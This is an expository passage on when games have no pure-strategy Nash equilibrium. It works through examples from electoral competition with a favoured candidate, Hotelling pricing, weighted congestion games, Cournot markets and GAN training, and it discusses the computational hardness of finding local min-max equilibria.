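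For example, with five positions and a median voter equally likely to be at any of them, neither candidate takes either end position. The favourite takes the centre 50% of the time and each neighbouring position 25% of the time. The underdog takes the centre 25% of the time and each neighbouring position 37.5% of the time, and wins 30% of elections. As the gaps between positions and the favourite's advantage shrink together, the equilibrium approaches the familiar one with both candidates at the median.

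Uncertainty about the median voter's position helps the weaker candidate. *Mixed strategy equilibrium in a Downsian model with a favored candidate* (2012) derives upper and lower bounds on each candidate's chance of winning for any symmetric distribution of the median voter, and the underdog's bounds rise with this uncertainty. Across the experiment's three treatments, the underdog's predicted chance likewise falls from 30% to 18% as the median voter becomes more likely to be at the centre.

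Hummel (2010), in *On the nature of equilibria in a Downsian model with candidate valence*, studied leads large enough that a voter may choose the favourite even when they strictly prefer the underdog's policy. The favourite then has an unbroken range of equally good moderate positions, and the underdog has one range to the left and another to the right.

If candidates can stand anywhere on the line, the favourite may not need to randomise. Aragones and Xefteris (2012) found an equilibrium in which the favourite always takes the expected median position and the underdog randomises symmetrically around it. This requires that the median voter's position varies little compared with the favourite's advantage, and that one position is the most likely, with others less likely the further they are from it. Voters' utility must also be concave, so that each further step from their ideal policy lowers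 their utility at least as much as the last.

A worked example shows how this operates. Suppose a voter's dislike of a policy grows with the square of its distance, and the favourite stands at 0. A median voter at m prefers an underdog at d > 0 only if m² − (m − d)² > δ, which means

m > d/2 + δ/(2d).

The underdog wants this threshold to be as low as possible. It is lowest at d = √δ, where the threshold is also √δ. The underdog's best positions are therefore √δ to the left or right, and the underdog tosses a coin to choose between them.

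If the median voter's position is normally distributed around 0 with a standard deviation of half of √δ, the underdog wins about 2.3% of the time. Moving towards one of the underdog's two positions would protect the favourite on that side but expose it on the other. A move of a tenth of √δ in either direction would raise the underdog's chance to about 2.4%, so the favourite stays at the centre. This equilibrium is semi-mixed, like the one in the Tullock contest. It would disappear if the standard deviation were above √δ, because the favourite would then gain by leaving the centre.

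### When definite positions return

The chase occurs only if the candidates are uncertain about the median voter's position. If both know it, the favourite can stand there and win every time. The underdog then loses from every position and has no reason to move, so any underdog position gives a pure-strategy equilibrium. A pure-strategy equilibrium also exists when the favourite's advantage is very large. In the three-position example, a favourite whose advantage is at least as large as the gap between neighbouring positions always wins from the centre. Kalandrakis (2023), in *Generalized medians and electoral competition with valence*, gives conditions on the size of the advantage that guarantee a pure-strategy equilibrium for any number of candidates, and that are essentially necessary when there are two.

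Candidates who care about policy may also settle on definite positions. Groseclose (2001), in *A model of candidate location when one candidate has a valence advantage*, added valence to the Calvert-Wittman model, in which candidates care about both winning and which policy the winner carries out. A right-wing favourite who copies a left-wing underdog then wins but must carry out a left-wing policy, so copying is less attractive. Palfrey explains that a pure-strategy equilibrium can exist if there is enough uncertainty about the voters, and that the underdog still takes the more extreme position.

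However, policy motives do not guarantee this outcome. According to *Uncertain candidates, valence, and the dynamics of candidate position-taking* (Bruter, Erikson and Strauss, 2010), models of this kind with one policy dimension have either an equilibrium in which the candidates take different positions or no equilibrium.

To illustrate the second case with the three-position example, suppose the underdog's ideal policy is on the left and the favourite's is on the right. Each candidate gains 1 from winning and loses 1 for each step between the winner's policy and their own ideal. When the favourite is in the centre and the underdog is on the left, the favourite now moves right instead of copying, because this keeps the favourite's chance of winning at 2/3 and gives a better policy after a win. The underdog then takes the empty centre, the favourite returns there to win for certain, and the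 underdog goes back to the left. The sequence of moves is different, but there is still no pure-strategy equilibrium.

Aragones and Palfrey (2005), in *Electoral Competition Between Two Candidates of Different Quality*, assumed that each candidate's ideal policy, and how much they care about it compared with winning, are private information. A pure-strategy equilibrium then always exists. Each candidate takes a definite position that suits their own views, but the rival, who does not know those views, can only assign probabilities to it. As the candidates' interest in policy shrinks towards zero, the distribution of positions approaches the mixed equilibrium of the original model. Small private differences in conviction are therefore enough to produce the behaviour that equilibrium predicts, even though neither candidate chooses at random.

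Bernhardt, Buisseret and Hidir (2019) studied elections across many districts in which one party's initial lead can shrink or even reverse during the campaign, and parties want more seats as well as a majority. If the lead is small, both parties aim at the median voter, since the weaker one may yet be ahead on polling day. If it is moderate, the weaker party retreats towards its core supporters while the stronger one keeps the centre. If it is large, the stronger party moves towards its rival to win over the rival's moderate supporters and increase its majority.

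### Shops that choose prices

Hotelling's own model had a similar problem, although its two sellers were equal. Edgeworth had argued that prices would never settle. Hotelling replied that a shop charging slightly more than its rival keeps some of its customers, so its sales fall gradually as its price rises. Gabszewicz and Thisse (1986), in *On the Nature of Competition with Differentiated Products*, recall his belief that price instability disappears once sellers offer different products or have different locations. Hotelling also concluded that both shops would move towards the centre of the market.

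d'Aspremont, Gabszewicz and Thisse (1979), in *On Hotelling's "Stability in Competition"*, showed that this argument fails when the shops are close together. Suppose customers live evenly along a street of length 1 and each buys one unit from the shop with the lower total of price and travel cost. Travel costs 1 per unit of distance, and production costs nothing. The two shops stand at distance a from opposite ends of the street.

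If the shops divide the market, the only candidate for an equilibrium has both charging 1 and earning 1/2. But if one shop charged just under 2a, even customers next door to its rival would find it cheaper to travel to it. So would everyone living beyond the rival, because they pass the rival's door on the way. The shop would serve the whole street and earn almost 2a, which is more than 1/2 if a is above 1/4. So there is no equilibrium in prices when both shops stand inside the middle half of the street, unless they stand at exactly the same point, where Bertrand's result applies and both charge zero.

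With a = 0.3, shops that take turns playing best responses raise prices gradually and then cut them sharply, the reverse of a petrol price cycle. If both start at 1, their successive prices are about 0.59, 0.80, 0.90, 0.49, 0.75, 0.87 and 0.47. Each sharp cut comes after one shop charges more than about 0.81, when the other lowers its price enough to capture the whole street.

Unequal locations make the problem worse. Two shops 0.6 apart have an equilibrium if each is 0.2 from its end of the street, but not if one is 0.1 from its end and the other 0.3. Then the only possible equilibrium prices are 0.93 for the shop nearer its end and 1.07 for the other. The shop nearer its end earns 0.436 at those prices but could earn almost 0.467 by undercutting its rival. It has fewer customers between itself and its end of the street, so it loses less revenue when it cuts its price to win the rival's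 customers.

Pitchik and Osborne (1987) note that a mixed-strategy equilibrium exists for every pair of locations. d'Aspremont and colleagues found that a pure-strategy equilibrium also exists for every pair if travel costs grow with the square of the distance. The shops then want to move as far apart as possible, the reverse of what Hotelling had concluded. With squared costs, the customers living beyond the rival no longer all switch at once, but d'Aspremont and colleagues caution that removing such jumps is not enough to guarantee an equilibrium. They had worked out another example in which travel costs also rise faster and faster with distance, but no price equilibrium exists.

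## Can drivers or data flows of different sizes fail to settle on routes?

Drivers who all add the same amount to traffic always have a set of routes that none of them wants to change. If one of them drives a lorry that slows a road more than a car does, such a set may not exist, and two vehicles can keep switching routes forever. Both drivers want a quick journey and neither gains from the other's delay, unlike two candidates in an election, whose aims are opposed.

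### Rosenthal's potential

In a congestion game, each player chooses a route made of one or more links, such as roads or data lines. The delay on each link depends on its load, the number of players using it, and a player's total delay is the sum of the delays along its route. Robert Rosenthal introduced these games in 1973 and proved that they always have a pure-strategy equilibrium.

His proof uses a potential. Because players here want low costs, the potential falls with each profitable move. For each link, it adds up the costs that the users would face if they joined one at a time:

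P = the sum over all links e of cₑ(1) + cₑ(2) + … + cₑ(nₑ),

where nₑ is the number of players on link e. Suppose three drivers choose between a narrow road, which takes 10, 20 or 30 minutes with one, two or three drivers, and a wide road, which takes 16, 18 or 20:

| Drivers on narrow road | Drivers on wide road | Time on narrow road | Time on wide road | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 30 | – | 10 + 20 + 30 = 60 |
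| 2 | 1 | 20 | 16 | 10 + 20 + 16 = 46 |
| 1 | 2 | 10 | 18 | 10 + 16 + 18 = 44 |
| 0 | 3 | – | 20 | 16 + 18 + 20 = 54 |

If all three start on the narrow road, the first to leave saves 14 minutes and the second saves 2, and P falls by the same amount each time. The third would lose 10 minutes by leaving, so this is an equilibrium.

The match is exact because any driver on a road can be counted as the last to join it, so the last term in that road's sum is that driver's own travel time. Leaving the road removes this term, and joining another adds a term equal to the driver's travel time there.

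### Where unequal weights break the argument

In a weighted congestion game, a link's cost depends on the total weight of its users, so the sum that defines the potential can depend on the order in which they join. Suppose a car has weight 1, a lorry has weight 2, and a road with load x takes x² minutes. Adding each driver's travel time on joining gives 4 + 9 = 13 if the lorry joins first and 1 + 9 = 10 if the car joins first. The potential has to be 13 to match what the car driver saves by leaving and 10 to match what the lorry driver saves, so no single function can match both savings.

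Without a potential, Rosenthal's guarantee no longer applies, but a particular game may still have an equilibrium. In 2001, Libman and Orda gave the first example of a game without one. Two other versions followed in 2005, one by Fotakis, Kontogiannis and Spirakis and one by Goemans, Mirrokni and Vetta in *Sink Equilibria and Convergence*. All three examples have two players, with weights 1 and 2, who travel between the same two points.

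Milchtaich (2015), in *Network Topology and Equilibrium Existence in Weighted Network Congestion Games*, gives a version with simple costs. A car and a lorry travel from a start to a destination, with a north junction and a south junction in between:

| Road | Cost at load x | Car alone | Lorry alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: start to north junction | 9x²/8 | 1.125 | 4.5 | 10.125 |
| 2: start to south junction | 27 | 27 | 27 | 27 |
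| 3: north junction to destination | 32 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| 4: south junction to destination | 5x | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| 5: north to south junction, one way | 15x | 15 | 30 | 45 |
| 6: start to destination | 31x | 31 | 62 | 93 |

There are four routes: North (roads 1 and 3), South (2 and 4), Cross (1, 5 and 4) and Direct (6). The best responses, with the cost of the next-best route in brackets, are:

| Other vehicle's route | Car's best response | Lorry's best response |
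|---|---|---|
| North | Cross, 30.125 (Direct, 31) | South, 37 (North, 42.125) |
| South | Direct, 31 (Cross, 31.125) | North, 36.5 (South, 42) |
| Cross | Direct, 31 (South, 42) | South, 42 (North, 42.125) |
| Direct | Cross, 21.125 (South, 32) | North, 36.5 (South, 37) |

None of the 16 pairs of routes consists of two best responses. If the car starts on Cross and the lorry on South, they cycle as follows:

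1. The car switches to Direct and saves 0.125 minutes.
2. The lorry switches to North and saves 0.5.
3. The car returns to Cross and saves 0.875.
4. The lorry returns to South and saves 0.125.

The cycle arises because the drivers disagree about which road is worse to share. When the car takes Cross, it shares road 1 with a lorry on North, or road 4 with a lorry on South. The lorry adds 9 minutes to the car's time on road 1 and 10 on road 4, so the car driver would rather share road 1. The car adds 5.625 minutes to the lorry's time on road 1 and 5 on road 4, so the lorry driver would rather share road 4.

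Closing road 6 would end the cycle. The car would then stay on Cross and the lorry on South.

### Cost functions that restore the guarantee

If the travel time on every road has the affine form ax + b, the drivers cannot disagree in this way. On any road they share, the lorry adds 2a to the car's time and the car adds a to the lorry's, whoever else is there. The car's added time is always twice the lorry's, so both drivers rank the roads in the same order by how much time sharing adds.

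A potential also exists when costs are affine. Each move only has to lower P by the mover's saving multiplied by the mover's weight. When each player's cost is multiplied by its weight, the sum for a shared road is 2(2a + b) + (3a + b) if the lorry joins first, and (a + b) + 2(3a + b) if the car does. Both equal 7a + 3b. For any two weights v and w, the sum is a(v² + vw + w²) + b(v + w), whichever player joins first. Fotakis and colleagues used a potential of this kind to prove that every weighted congestion game with affine costs has a pure-strategy equilibrium.

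Exponential costs work too, with a different multiplier. If a road with load x costs e^(φx), with φ positive, the multiplier for the saving of a player of weight w is 1 − e^(−φw). When players of weights v and w join in turn, each player's cost on joining times their multiplier is e^(φv) − 1 for the first and e^(φ(v + w)) − e^(φv) for the second. These add up to e^(φ(v + w)) − 1, which depends only on the total load. The multiplier depends on φ, so φ must be the same on every road.

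Harks and Klimm (2012), in *On the Existence of Pure Nash Equilibria in Weighted Congestion Games*, proved that continuous costs guarantee a pure-strategy equilibrium for every set of players, weights and routes only if they are all affine or all have the form ae^(φx) + b, with a common φ. This restriction is necessary even for games with three players. For two players, it is enough that all the costs that vary with load are monotonic and are rescaled and shifted copies of one function. The ratio between the delays that the two players cause each other is then the same on every road.

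A third player can change that ratio. In an example from Harks and Klimm, all six roads cost the cube of their load. The car takes roads 1, 2 and 3 or roads 4, 5 and 6. The lorry takes roads 1, 2 and 4 or roads 3, 5 and 6. A second car always uses roads 3 and 4. The first car and the lorry therefore share either two otherwise empty roads or one road that the second car also uses:

| | Sharing two empty roads | Sharing one road with the second car |
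|---|---|---|
| **First car's cost** | 10 + 2 × 26 = 62 | 10 + 56 = 66 |
| **Lorry's cost** | 43 + 2 × 19 = 81 | 43 + 37 = 80 |

The first number in each sum is what the vehicle's total would be if the other vehicle were absent. The car driver prefers the first arrangement and the lorry driver prefers the second, and either can change the arrangement by switching routes. All four combinations of routes therefore form a loop, as in matching pennies.

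Harks and Klimm point out that the usual formula for travel time on roads, from the US Bureau of Public Roads, uses the fourth power of the load. A common formula for delay in data networks is 1/(u − x), where u is a link's capacity and x is its load. Neither formula is affine or exponential, so each allows a three-player game without a pure-strategy equilibrium.

### Simple networks

Limiting the available routes can also restore the guarantee. If each player uses just one of several parallel roads, an equilibrium exists for any weights, as long as adding load never shortens a road's delay. When a player switches roads to reduce its own delay, it can slow only the players already on the new road. Their delay now equals the switcher's, which is shorter than the switcher's delay before the move. Each switch therefore removes one long delay and can create only shorter ones, so the players eventually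 run out of switches that help them.

The guarantee extends to players who need several links if their options form a structure called a matroid, for example if each player can take any three links from a list. *Pure Nash Equilibria in Weighted Congestion Games with Complementarities and Beyond* attributes this result to Ackermann, Röglin and Vöcking. They also showed that for any other structure of options, there is a game with no equilibrium.

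For journeys between one start and one destination, Milchtaich identified every network that always has an equilibrium. These are parallel roads, a few small networks with three main routes, and chains of such networks. The example's network belongs to this group only if road 6 is removed.

On larger networks, players with unequal weights can face any pattern of incentives. Milchtaich proved in 2013 that every finite game can be represented as a weighted congestion game on a road network, if some roads are closed to some players. When all players have equal weights, only exact potential games can be represented this way.

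### Equal weights but different tastes

Players can also differ in how they value each resource. In *Congestion Games with Player-Specific Payoff Functions*, Milchtaich (1996) studied players of equal weight who each pick one resource, such as a car park. Each player has their own payoff from each car park, which never rises as more people use it. These games may not have a potential function, but they always have a pure-strategy equilibrium.

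The proof adds people one at a time. Suppose nobody wants to move until a newcomer picks a car park. Only the people there can now want to leave. If one of them moves to another car park, someone there may want to leave, and so on. After each move, the chosen car park is as full as it will get during this process, and all the others are as empty as they will get. The mover's choice therefore remains a best response, so nobody moves twice and the chain ends.

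Best responses can nevertheless cycle if everyone is present from the start. In Milchtaich's example, with the payoffs multiplied by six, a person's first choice is worth 4 alone and −2 if shared with one other person. Their second choice is worth 2 alone and −1 if shared, and the remaining car park is always much worse. Person 1 ranks C first and B second, person 2 ranks A first and C second, and person 3 ranks B first and A second. If they take turns in that order, they move as follows:

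| Move | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Mover's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | B | A | A | – |
| Person 1 | C | A | A | 2 to 4 |
| Person 2 | C | C | A | −2 to −1 |
| Person 3 | C | C | B | 2 to 4 |
| Person 1 | B | C | B | −2 to −1 |
| Person 2 | B | A | B | 2 to 4 |
| Person 3 | B | A | A | −2 to −1 |

In one equilibrium, all three players have their first choice to themselves, but this order of moves never gets them there. If the next player to move is picked at random, they reach an equilibrium with probability 1.

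A game in which players differ in both tastes and weights may have no pure-strategy equilibrium, even when each player picks only one resource. Milchtaich gives an example with three players of weights 1, 2 and 3. Each has two worthwhile options and wants to do the opposite of the player before, like the ring of three people who each want a different colour from their neighbour.

### How hard it is to find out

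Dunkel and Schulz (2008) proved in *On the Complexity of Pure-Strategy Nash Equilibria in Congestion and Local-Effect Games* that it is strongly NP-hard to decide whether a weighted congestion game on a network has a pure-strategy equilibrium. "Strongly" means that the problem stays hard even if all the numbers in it are small. Milchtaich showed that the problem is NP-complete even with two players.

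That proof starts from the car and the lorry. If the cost of road 1 falls from 9x²/8 to 10x²/9, the car on Cross and the lorry on North form an equilibrium. The lorry's cost is then exactly 42 on both North and South, so any extra cost on road 1 destroys the equilibrium. Milchtaich then puts a network of roads in front of road 1. The equilibrium survives only if the two vehicles can get through this network without sharing a road, and deciding whether they can is NP-complete.

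*Complexity of pure nash equilibria in player-specific network congestion games* reaches the same conclusion for players with equal weights and different tastes who choose routes through a network, and two players are again enough.

### Nearly settled routes

Drivers may not bother to change routes for a tiny saving. In an α-approximate equilibrium, nobody can cut their cost by more than a factor of α. With the original costs, the lorry on North and the car on Cross are very close to a true equilibrium, because the lorry driver could save only 0.125 of 42.125 minutes.

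Other games are further from having an equilibrium. *A Unifying Approximate Potential for Weighted Congestion Games* (2020) describes two-player games with polynomial costs in which, whatever routes the players choose, one of them could cut their cost by a factor of about 1.153, or 13%. It also reports that games with n players always have an approximate equilibrium, in which no player can cut their cost by more than a factor of n, and that no guarantee for games in general can be much better. For polynomial costs of degree d, the guaranteed factor is d + 1, or 5 for the fourth-power road formula. *Approximate pure nash equilibria in weighted congestion games* improves this to 4/3 for quadratic costs.

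Finding an approximate equilibrium can be hard even when all players have equal weights and Rosenthal's theorem guarantees an exact one. *PLS-complete problems with lexicographic cost functions* (2025) proves that finding an α-approximate equilibrium is PLS-complete for any computable α above 1. In a PLS-complete problem, the goal is to find a local optimum, such as a minimum of Rosenthal's potential, and no known method is always fast. This result covers congestion games in general, but special cases can be much easier. *Last-Iterate Equilibrium Learning in Symmetric Congestion Games under Semi-Bandit Feedback* (2026) notes that an exact equilibrium can be found quickly on a network if all players have equal weights and the same available routes. For unequal weights, *Approximate Pure Nash Equilibria in Weighted Congestion Games* (2011) gives a fast algorithm that achieves a constant approximation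 factor under mild restrictions.

Unequal weights can prevent a pure-strategy equilibrium only when individual players are big enough to change the congestion on a link. In models with infinitely many drivers, each with a negligible effect, a pure-strategy equilibrium exists under weak assumptions. *Non-Potential Congestion Games with a Continuum of Players* (2026) proves that a unique pure-strategy equilibrium exists in a model where drivers contribute differently to several kinds of congestion, even though the model has no potential function. Busy roads are close to having infinitely many small drivers, so missing equilibria are probably a greater concern for data networks, where a single flow can take up much of a link.

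## What if payoffs are smooth but not concave?

A game can have continuous payoffs and convex, compact choice sets and still lack a pure-strategy equilibrium. This can happen even if only one player's payoff dips in the middle, making that player's best response jump from one end of the range to the other. Economists have found conditions under which a pure-strategy equilibrium exists despite such dips, and have studied them most closely in quantity competition. In machine learning, where a strategy can consist of millions of neural-network parameters, payoffs are rarely concave. Researchers there often settle for weaker kinds of equilibrium, which can also be very hard to compute.

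### A pursuit game

Suppose two players each choose a point between 0 and 1. Player 1 chooses x and wants to be close to player 2. Player 2 chooses y and wants to be far from player 1, but pays c for each unit of distance from 0:

u₁ = −(x − y)², u₂ = (x − y)² − cy.

Player 1's payoff is concave and peaks at x = y. Player 2's payoff is U-shaped in y, so it is always highest at an endpoint. Player 2 earns x² by choosing 0 and (1 − x)² − c by choosing 1, and therefore chooses 1 if x is below (1 − c)/2 and 0 if x is above it.

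Player 1 always matches player 2, so in a pure-strategy equilibrium both players would have to be at the same end. If both are at 1, player 2 gets −c and would get 1 by moving to 0. If both are at 0, player 2 gets nothing and would get 1 − c by moving to 1. So the game has no pure-strategy equilibrium when 0 ≤ c < 1. At c = 1, player 2 no longer gains by leaving 0, and (0, 0) becomes an equilibrium.

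With c = 0, players who start at (0, 0) and take turns go through four steps:

1. Player 2 moves to 1.
2. Player 1 follows to 1.
3. Player 2 moves back to 0.
4. Player 1 follows to 0.

In an earlier example, player 2 wanted to choose the opposite of player 1's number. That game had the same kind of cycle but also had an equilibrium in the middle. Player 2's payoff was concave, so player 2's best response moved continuously through the middle. Here player 2's best response skips the middle, and player 1's composite response jumps from 1 down to 0.

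The game does have a semi-mixed equilibrium. Player 1's best response to a random y is the average of y. With c = 0, player 1 chooses 1/2, and player 2 chooses 0 or 1 with equal probability and earns 1/4 from either choice. For any c below 1, player 1 chooses (1 − c)/2, which is also the probability that player 2 chooses 1. As c approaches 1, this equilibrium converges smoothly to (0, 0).

At c = 0 the game is zero-sum. If player 1 commits first, the best choice is 1/2, and player 2 gets 1/4. If player 2 commits first, player 1 matches the choice and player 2 gets nothing. These two values would be equal if the game had a pure-strategy equilibrium, so it has none. In a min-max problem, one player chooses x to minimize a function and the other chooses y to maximize it. *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis, 2020) uses player 2's payoff here,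 (x − y)², as its simplest example of such a problem without a solution.

### When a dip does no harm

Nishimura and Friedman's 1981 condition allows payoffs to dip as long as, at every combination of choices that is not an equilibrium, some player's best responses are all higher or all lower than that player's current choice. If a choice consists of several numbers, this only has to hold for one of them.

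A graph shows why this works. In the pursuit game with c = 0, player 1's best responses form the diagonal of a square. Player 2's run along the top edge until x = 1/2 and along the bottom edge after that. If we fill the gap with a vertical line, the two graphs cross at (1/2, 1/2). Kakutani's theorem guarantees such a crossing in general, but it may be false, meaning that a player's choice lies between two best responses without being one itself. Nishimura and Friedman's condition rules out false crossings because, as Reny explains, a player's choice cannot lie between best responses that are all on one side of it.

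The pursuit game meets the condition at every point except (1/2, 1/2), and that one exception is enough to leave the game without a pure-strategy equilibrium. If x and y differ, player 1's only best response lies on one side of x. If they are equal but not 1/2, player 2's only best response is the more distant end. At (1/2, 1/2), player 1 is already playing a best response, and player 2's best responses are 0 and 1, one on each side of 1/2.

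Bich (2009), in *Existence of pure Nash equilibria in discontinuous and non quasiconcave games*, measures how far a payoff departs from quasi-concavity. When choices are single numbers and payoffs are continuous, the measure is the depth of the dip in a player's payoff at their current choice. This depth is the smaller of the best payoffs available on the two sides, counting the current choice as part of both, minus the current payoff. An equilibrium exists if, at every combination of choices that is not an equilibrium, some player could gain more than the depth of their own dip by changing only their own choice.

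If both players in the pursuit game stand at 0.3, player 2 could gain 0.09 by moving to 0 or 0.49 by moving to 1. The larger gain exceeds the depth of the dip, which is 0.09. At 1/2, either move gains 0.25, which is also the depth of the dip, so Bich's condition fails at the same point as Nishimura and Friedman's. The two conditions always agree in this setting, because the larger gain exceeds the dip exactly when moving to one end gains more than moving to the other. Bich's condition has the advantage that it can be checked directly from the payoffs, and it also covers payoffs that jump.

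One of Bich's examples is similar to the pursuit game but has equilibria. Player 1 gets −|x − y| and player 2 gets (1/2 − x)|x − y|, so player 2 moves away when player 1 is in the left half and moves closer when player 1 is in the right half. If both stand at 0.3, the dip in player 2's payoff is 0.06 deep, and player 2 can gain 0.14 by moving to 1. The dip flattens as x approaches 1/2, and it is an equilibrium for both players to stand at the same point anywhere from 1/2 to 1.

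McLennan, Monteiro and Tourky (2011) and Barelli and Meneghel (2013) extended existence theorems to games whose payoffs have both dips and jumps. Reny describes these extensions and gives a more general condition that includes Nishimura and Friedman's. Crettez, Nessah and Tazdaït (2025) have since weakened Reny's condition.

### Quantity competition

In Cournot's 1838 model, firms choose how much to produce, and the price depends on their total output. A firm's profit can have two peaks if the firm can sell either a little at a high price or a lot at a low one. Novshek (1985), in *On the Existence of Cournot Equilibrium*, gives an example where this happens and unequal costs remove the equilibrium.

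In this example, the price falls from 2 to 1.01 as output rises from 0 to 0.99. It then barely changes until output reaches 5.26, where it collapses. Each unit costs firm 1 about 1.10 and firm 2 about 0.95, so only firm 2 can make money on the flat part of the demand curve. If they take turns playing best responses, they move as follows:

| Move | Firm 1 produces | Firm 2 produces | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
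| Start | 0 | 0.524 | 1.48 |
| Firm 1 enters | 0.188 | 0.524 | 1.29 |
| Firm 2 floods the market | 0.188 | 5.076 | 1.00 |
| Firm 1 quits | 0 | 5.076 | 1.00 |
| Firm 2 cuts back | 0 | 0.524 | 1.48 |

Firm 2 floods the market whenever firm 1 produces more than 0.0525, because the high-price segment is then too small to be worth protecting. Two firms with firm 1's costs would have an equilibrium at about 0.30 each, and two with firm 2's costs would have one at about 2.63 each. Both cases fall under a theorem for identical firms with convex costs. McManus proved this theorem, and Roberts and Sonnenschein (1976) also established it in *On the existence of Cournot equilibrium without concave profit functions*.

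Identical firms lose this protection if they have fixed costs that they can avoid by shutting down, so a cycle can occur even without unequal costs. In another of Novshek's examples, each active firm pays 10 plus 1 per unit. A few customers will pay almost 100 and the rest will pay less than 14. A firm on its own produces 0.25 units and serves only the customers who will pay most. A second firm then enters with 3.125 units and the first shuts down. The second then cuts its output to 0.25, and the first enters again.

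Novshek's existence theorem allows the firms to differ and puts almost no limits on their costs, which must only never fall as output rises and meet a mild continuity condition. The main requirement is on demand:

P′(Q) + QP″(Q) ≤ 0

at every output where the price is positive. The price must also fall smoothly to zero at some finite output. Under this condition, the revenue from an extra unit falls as rivals produce more, so a firm never responds to higher rival output by producing more. Straight-line demand satisfies it. Novshek's unequal example fails it where the demand curve suddenly flattens. Benallou, Danau and Ziad (2012), in *On Cournot Markets*, show that demand with a constant price elasticity fails it too.

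With two firms, a pure-strategy equilibrium exists if each firm's best response falls as its rival produces more, even if the responses jump. This is because combining two falling responses gives a rising one, which must have a fixed point. For example, suppose P = 1 − Q and each firm's only cost is a fixed cost of 0.12, which it can avoid by producing nothing. A firm shuts down if its rival produces more than about 0.307, so its response drops from 0.346 to 0 at that point. There is no equilibrium in which both firms produce, because each would produce 1/3 and lose money. But there is an equilibrium in which one firm produces 1/2 and the other produces nothing.

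In a Tullock contest, the weak firm also drops out suddenly, but it returns because the stronger firm then spends less. Here, the remaining firm produces more after its rival leaves, so the rival stays out.

With three or more firms, the composite response is no longer enough to prove that an equilibrium exists, so Novshek searches over total output. For each total Q, he looks for outputs that would be best responses if the other firms produced the rest of Q. The search starts at the total where the price reaches zero and each firm's best response is to produce nothing, then lowers Q until the firms' outputs add up to Q. Jumps in the responses complicate the search, and sometimes Q has to be raised again, but the search always reaches an equilibrium.

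The demand condition is close to necessary. Novshek shows that if it fails at an output that could be optimal for some firm, some set of firms would have no equilibrium with that demand. Other theorems can still cover particular cases. *Efficiency Loss in a Cournot Oligopoly with Convex Market Demand* (2012) cites a 1996 result by Rabah Amir that requires the logarithm of the price to be concave in output. That condition allows P = e^(−Q), which fails Novshek's condition once Q exceeds 1. *Existence of Cournot Equilibrium in Large Markets* (Fraysse and Bamon, 1985) proves that firms with different, U-shaped average costs have an equilibrium if demand is large enough.

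### Generative adversarial networks

*On Tractable Φ-Equilibria in Non-Concave Games* (Cai, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2024) describes machine learning as a major source of games without concave payoffs. A well-known example is the generative adversarial network, or GAN, a pair of neural networks trained against each other. The generator turns random noise into artificial samples, such as images, and the discriminator scores samples to tell artificial ones from real data. One network's gain is the other's loss, and a pure strategy for each network is a complete set of its parameters.

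If the generator can reproduce the data exactly, there is an equilibrium in which the discriminator gives every sample the same score. But Farnia and Ozdaglar (2020), in *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria*, point out that such a generator would only copy its training examples, and that designers usually restrict generators to prevent this. They prove that with such restrictions, several standard types of GAN may have no pure-strategy equilibrium.

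This can happen even in one dimension with the second-order Wasserstein GAN, which compares distributions by the squared distance that samples would have to move. Suppose the data are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The generator's samples are also normal, with any mean m but a standard deviation of at most 1. The closest match to the data has m = 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

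These samples are too close to the centre, so the discriminator's best response gives a generated sample at z the score z². The generator's average score is then m² + 1, which is lowest at m = 0, so the generator gains by shifting all its samples to either side, and gains more the further it shifts them. If m has to stay between −1 and 1, its best response is one of the ends, say 1. The discriminator then changes the score to z² − 4z, which favours the left, and the generator's best response becomes −1. The mean keeps switching from end to end, as player 2 does in the pursuit game.

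Whether an equilibrium exists depends on which distribution is wider, the data's or the generator's. Farnia and Ozdaglar show that the Wasserstein versions do have an equilibrium if the data are narrower than anything the generator can produce. With a standard deviation of 1/2 for the data and at least 1 for the generator, the score becomes −z²/2, which peaks at the centre, so the generator cannot gain by moving its mean.

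Farnia and Ozdaglar also trained three standard types of GAN on images of handwritten digits and celebrity faces. After 200,000 generator updates, they froze the discriminator and kept training the generator alone. At an equilibrium, the generator could not have improved its payoff. In all six experiments its payoff improved rapidly, while its images lost all their quality. Training had therefore produced usable images without reaching even a local equilibrium, and that training had depended on the discriminator continuing to adapt.

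### Local equilibria

A local equilibrium only rules out gains from small changes. Daskalakis and colleagues define it for min-max problems as a point where neither player can gain as much as ε by moving a distance of at most δ. Such a point always exists if δ is below √(2ε/L), where L limits how fast the function's slopes can change. If δ is comparable to the whole range of choices, there may be no such point, and deciding whether there is one is NP-hard.

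Local equilibria can be far from real ones. In the pursuit game with c = 0, every pair with x = y is a local equilibrium for small enough steps. If both players stand at 0, player 2 gains only 0.0001 from a step of 0.01 but would gain 1 by moving to the other end. At each of these points, player 2 has the lowest payoff available against player 1's choice. Slopes alone don't distinguish this from a best response, because the slope is zero at the bottom of a dip as well as at the top of a peak.

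A learning algorithm can therefore settle in a game that has no pure-strategy equilibrium. In gradient descent-ascent, each player repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that improves their payoff fastest. If the players start at x = 0.4 and y = 0.5, both move right at the same speed, staying 0.1 apart until player 2 reaches 1. Player 1 then catches up, and they stop at (1, 1). Best-response dynamics would cycle from the same starting point.

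### The cost of finding a local equilibrium

Daskalakis and colleagues proved that finding a local equilibrium of a min-max problem is PPAD-complete if one player's available choices can depend on the other's choice. Problems in the class PPAD always have a solution, for the same reason that a path with one end must have another. But the path can be exponentially long, and no known method always finds the other end quickly. Finding a mixed equilibrium of a finite two-player game is also PPAD-complete.

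Cycles help explain the difficulty. If both players minimise the same function, that function is a potential, and an algorithm can use it to measure progress. In a min-max problem, one player lowers the function's value and the other raises it, so the same values can recur and the path of improving moves can form a loop.

The proof relied heavily on the joint constraints. *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (2024) showed that these constraints make the problem hard even when the function is linear in each player's choice. But in most applications each player has separate constraints, and *The Complexity of Symmetric Equilibria in Min-Max Optimization and Team Zero-Sum Games* (2025) still described the general problem as wide open.

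*The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Bernasconi and Castiglioni, 2026) settled the question by proving that the problem is PPAD-hard with separate constraints too. Many earlier hardness proofs for equilibria made one player imitate the other. That fails in a min-max problem because the imitated player gains by moving away from the imitator, as in the pursuit game. Bernasconi and Castiglioni instead combined two problems already known to be hard, so that any local equilibrium solves at least one of them.

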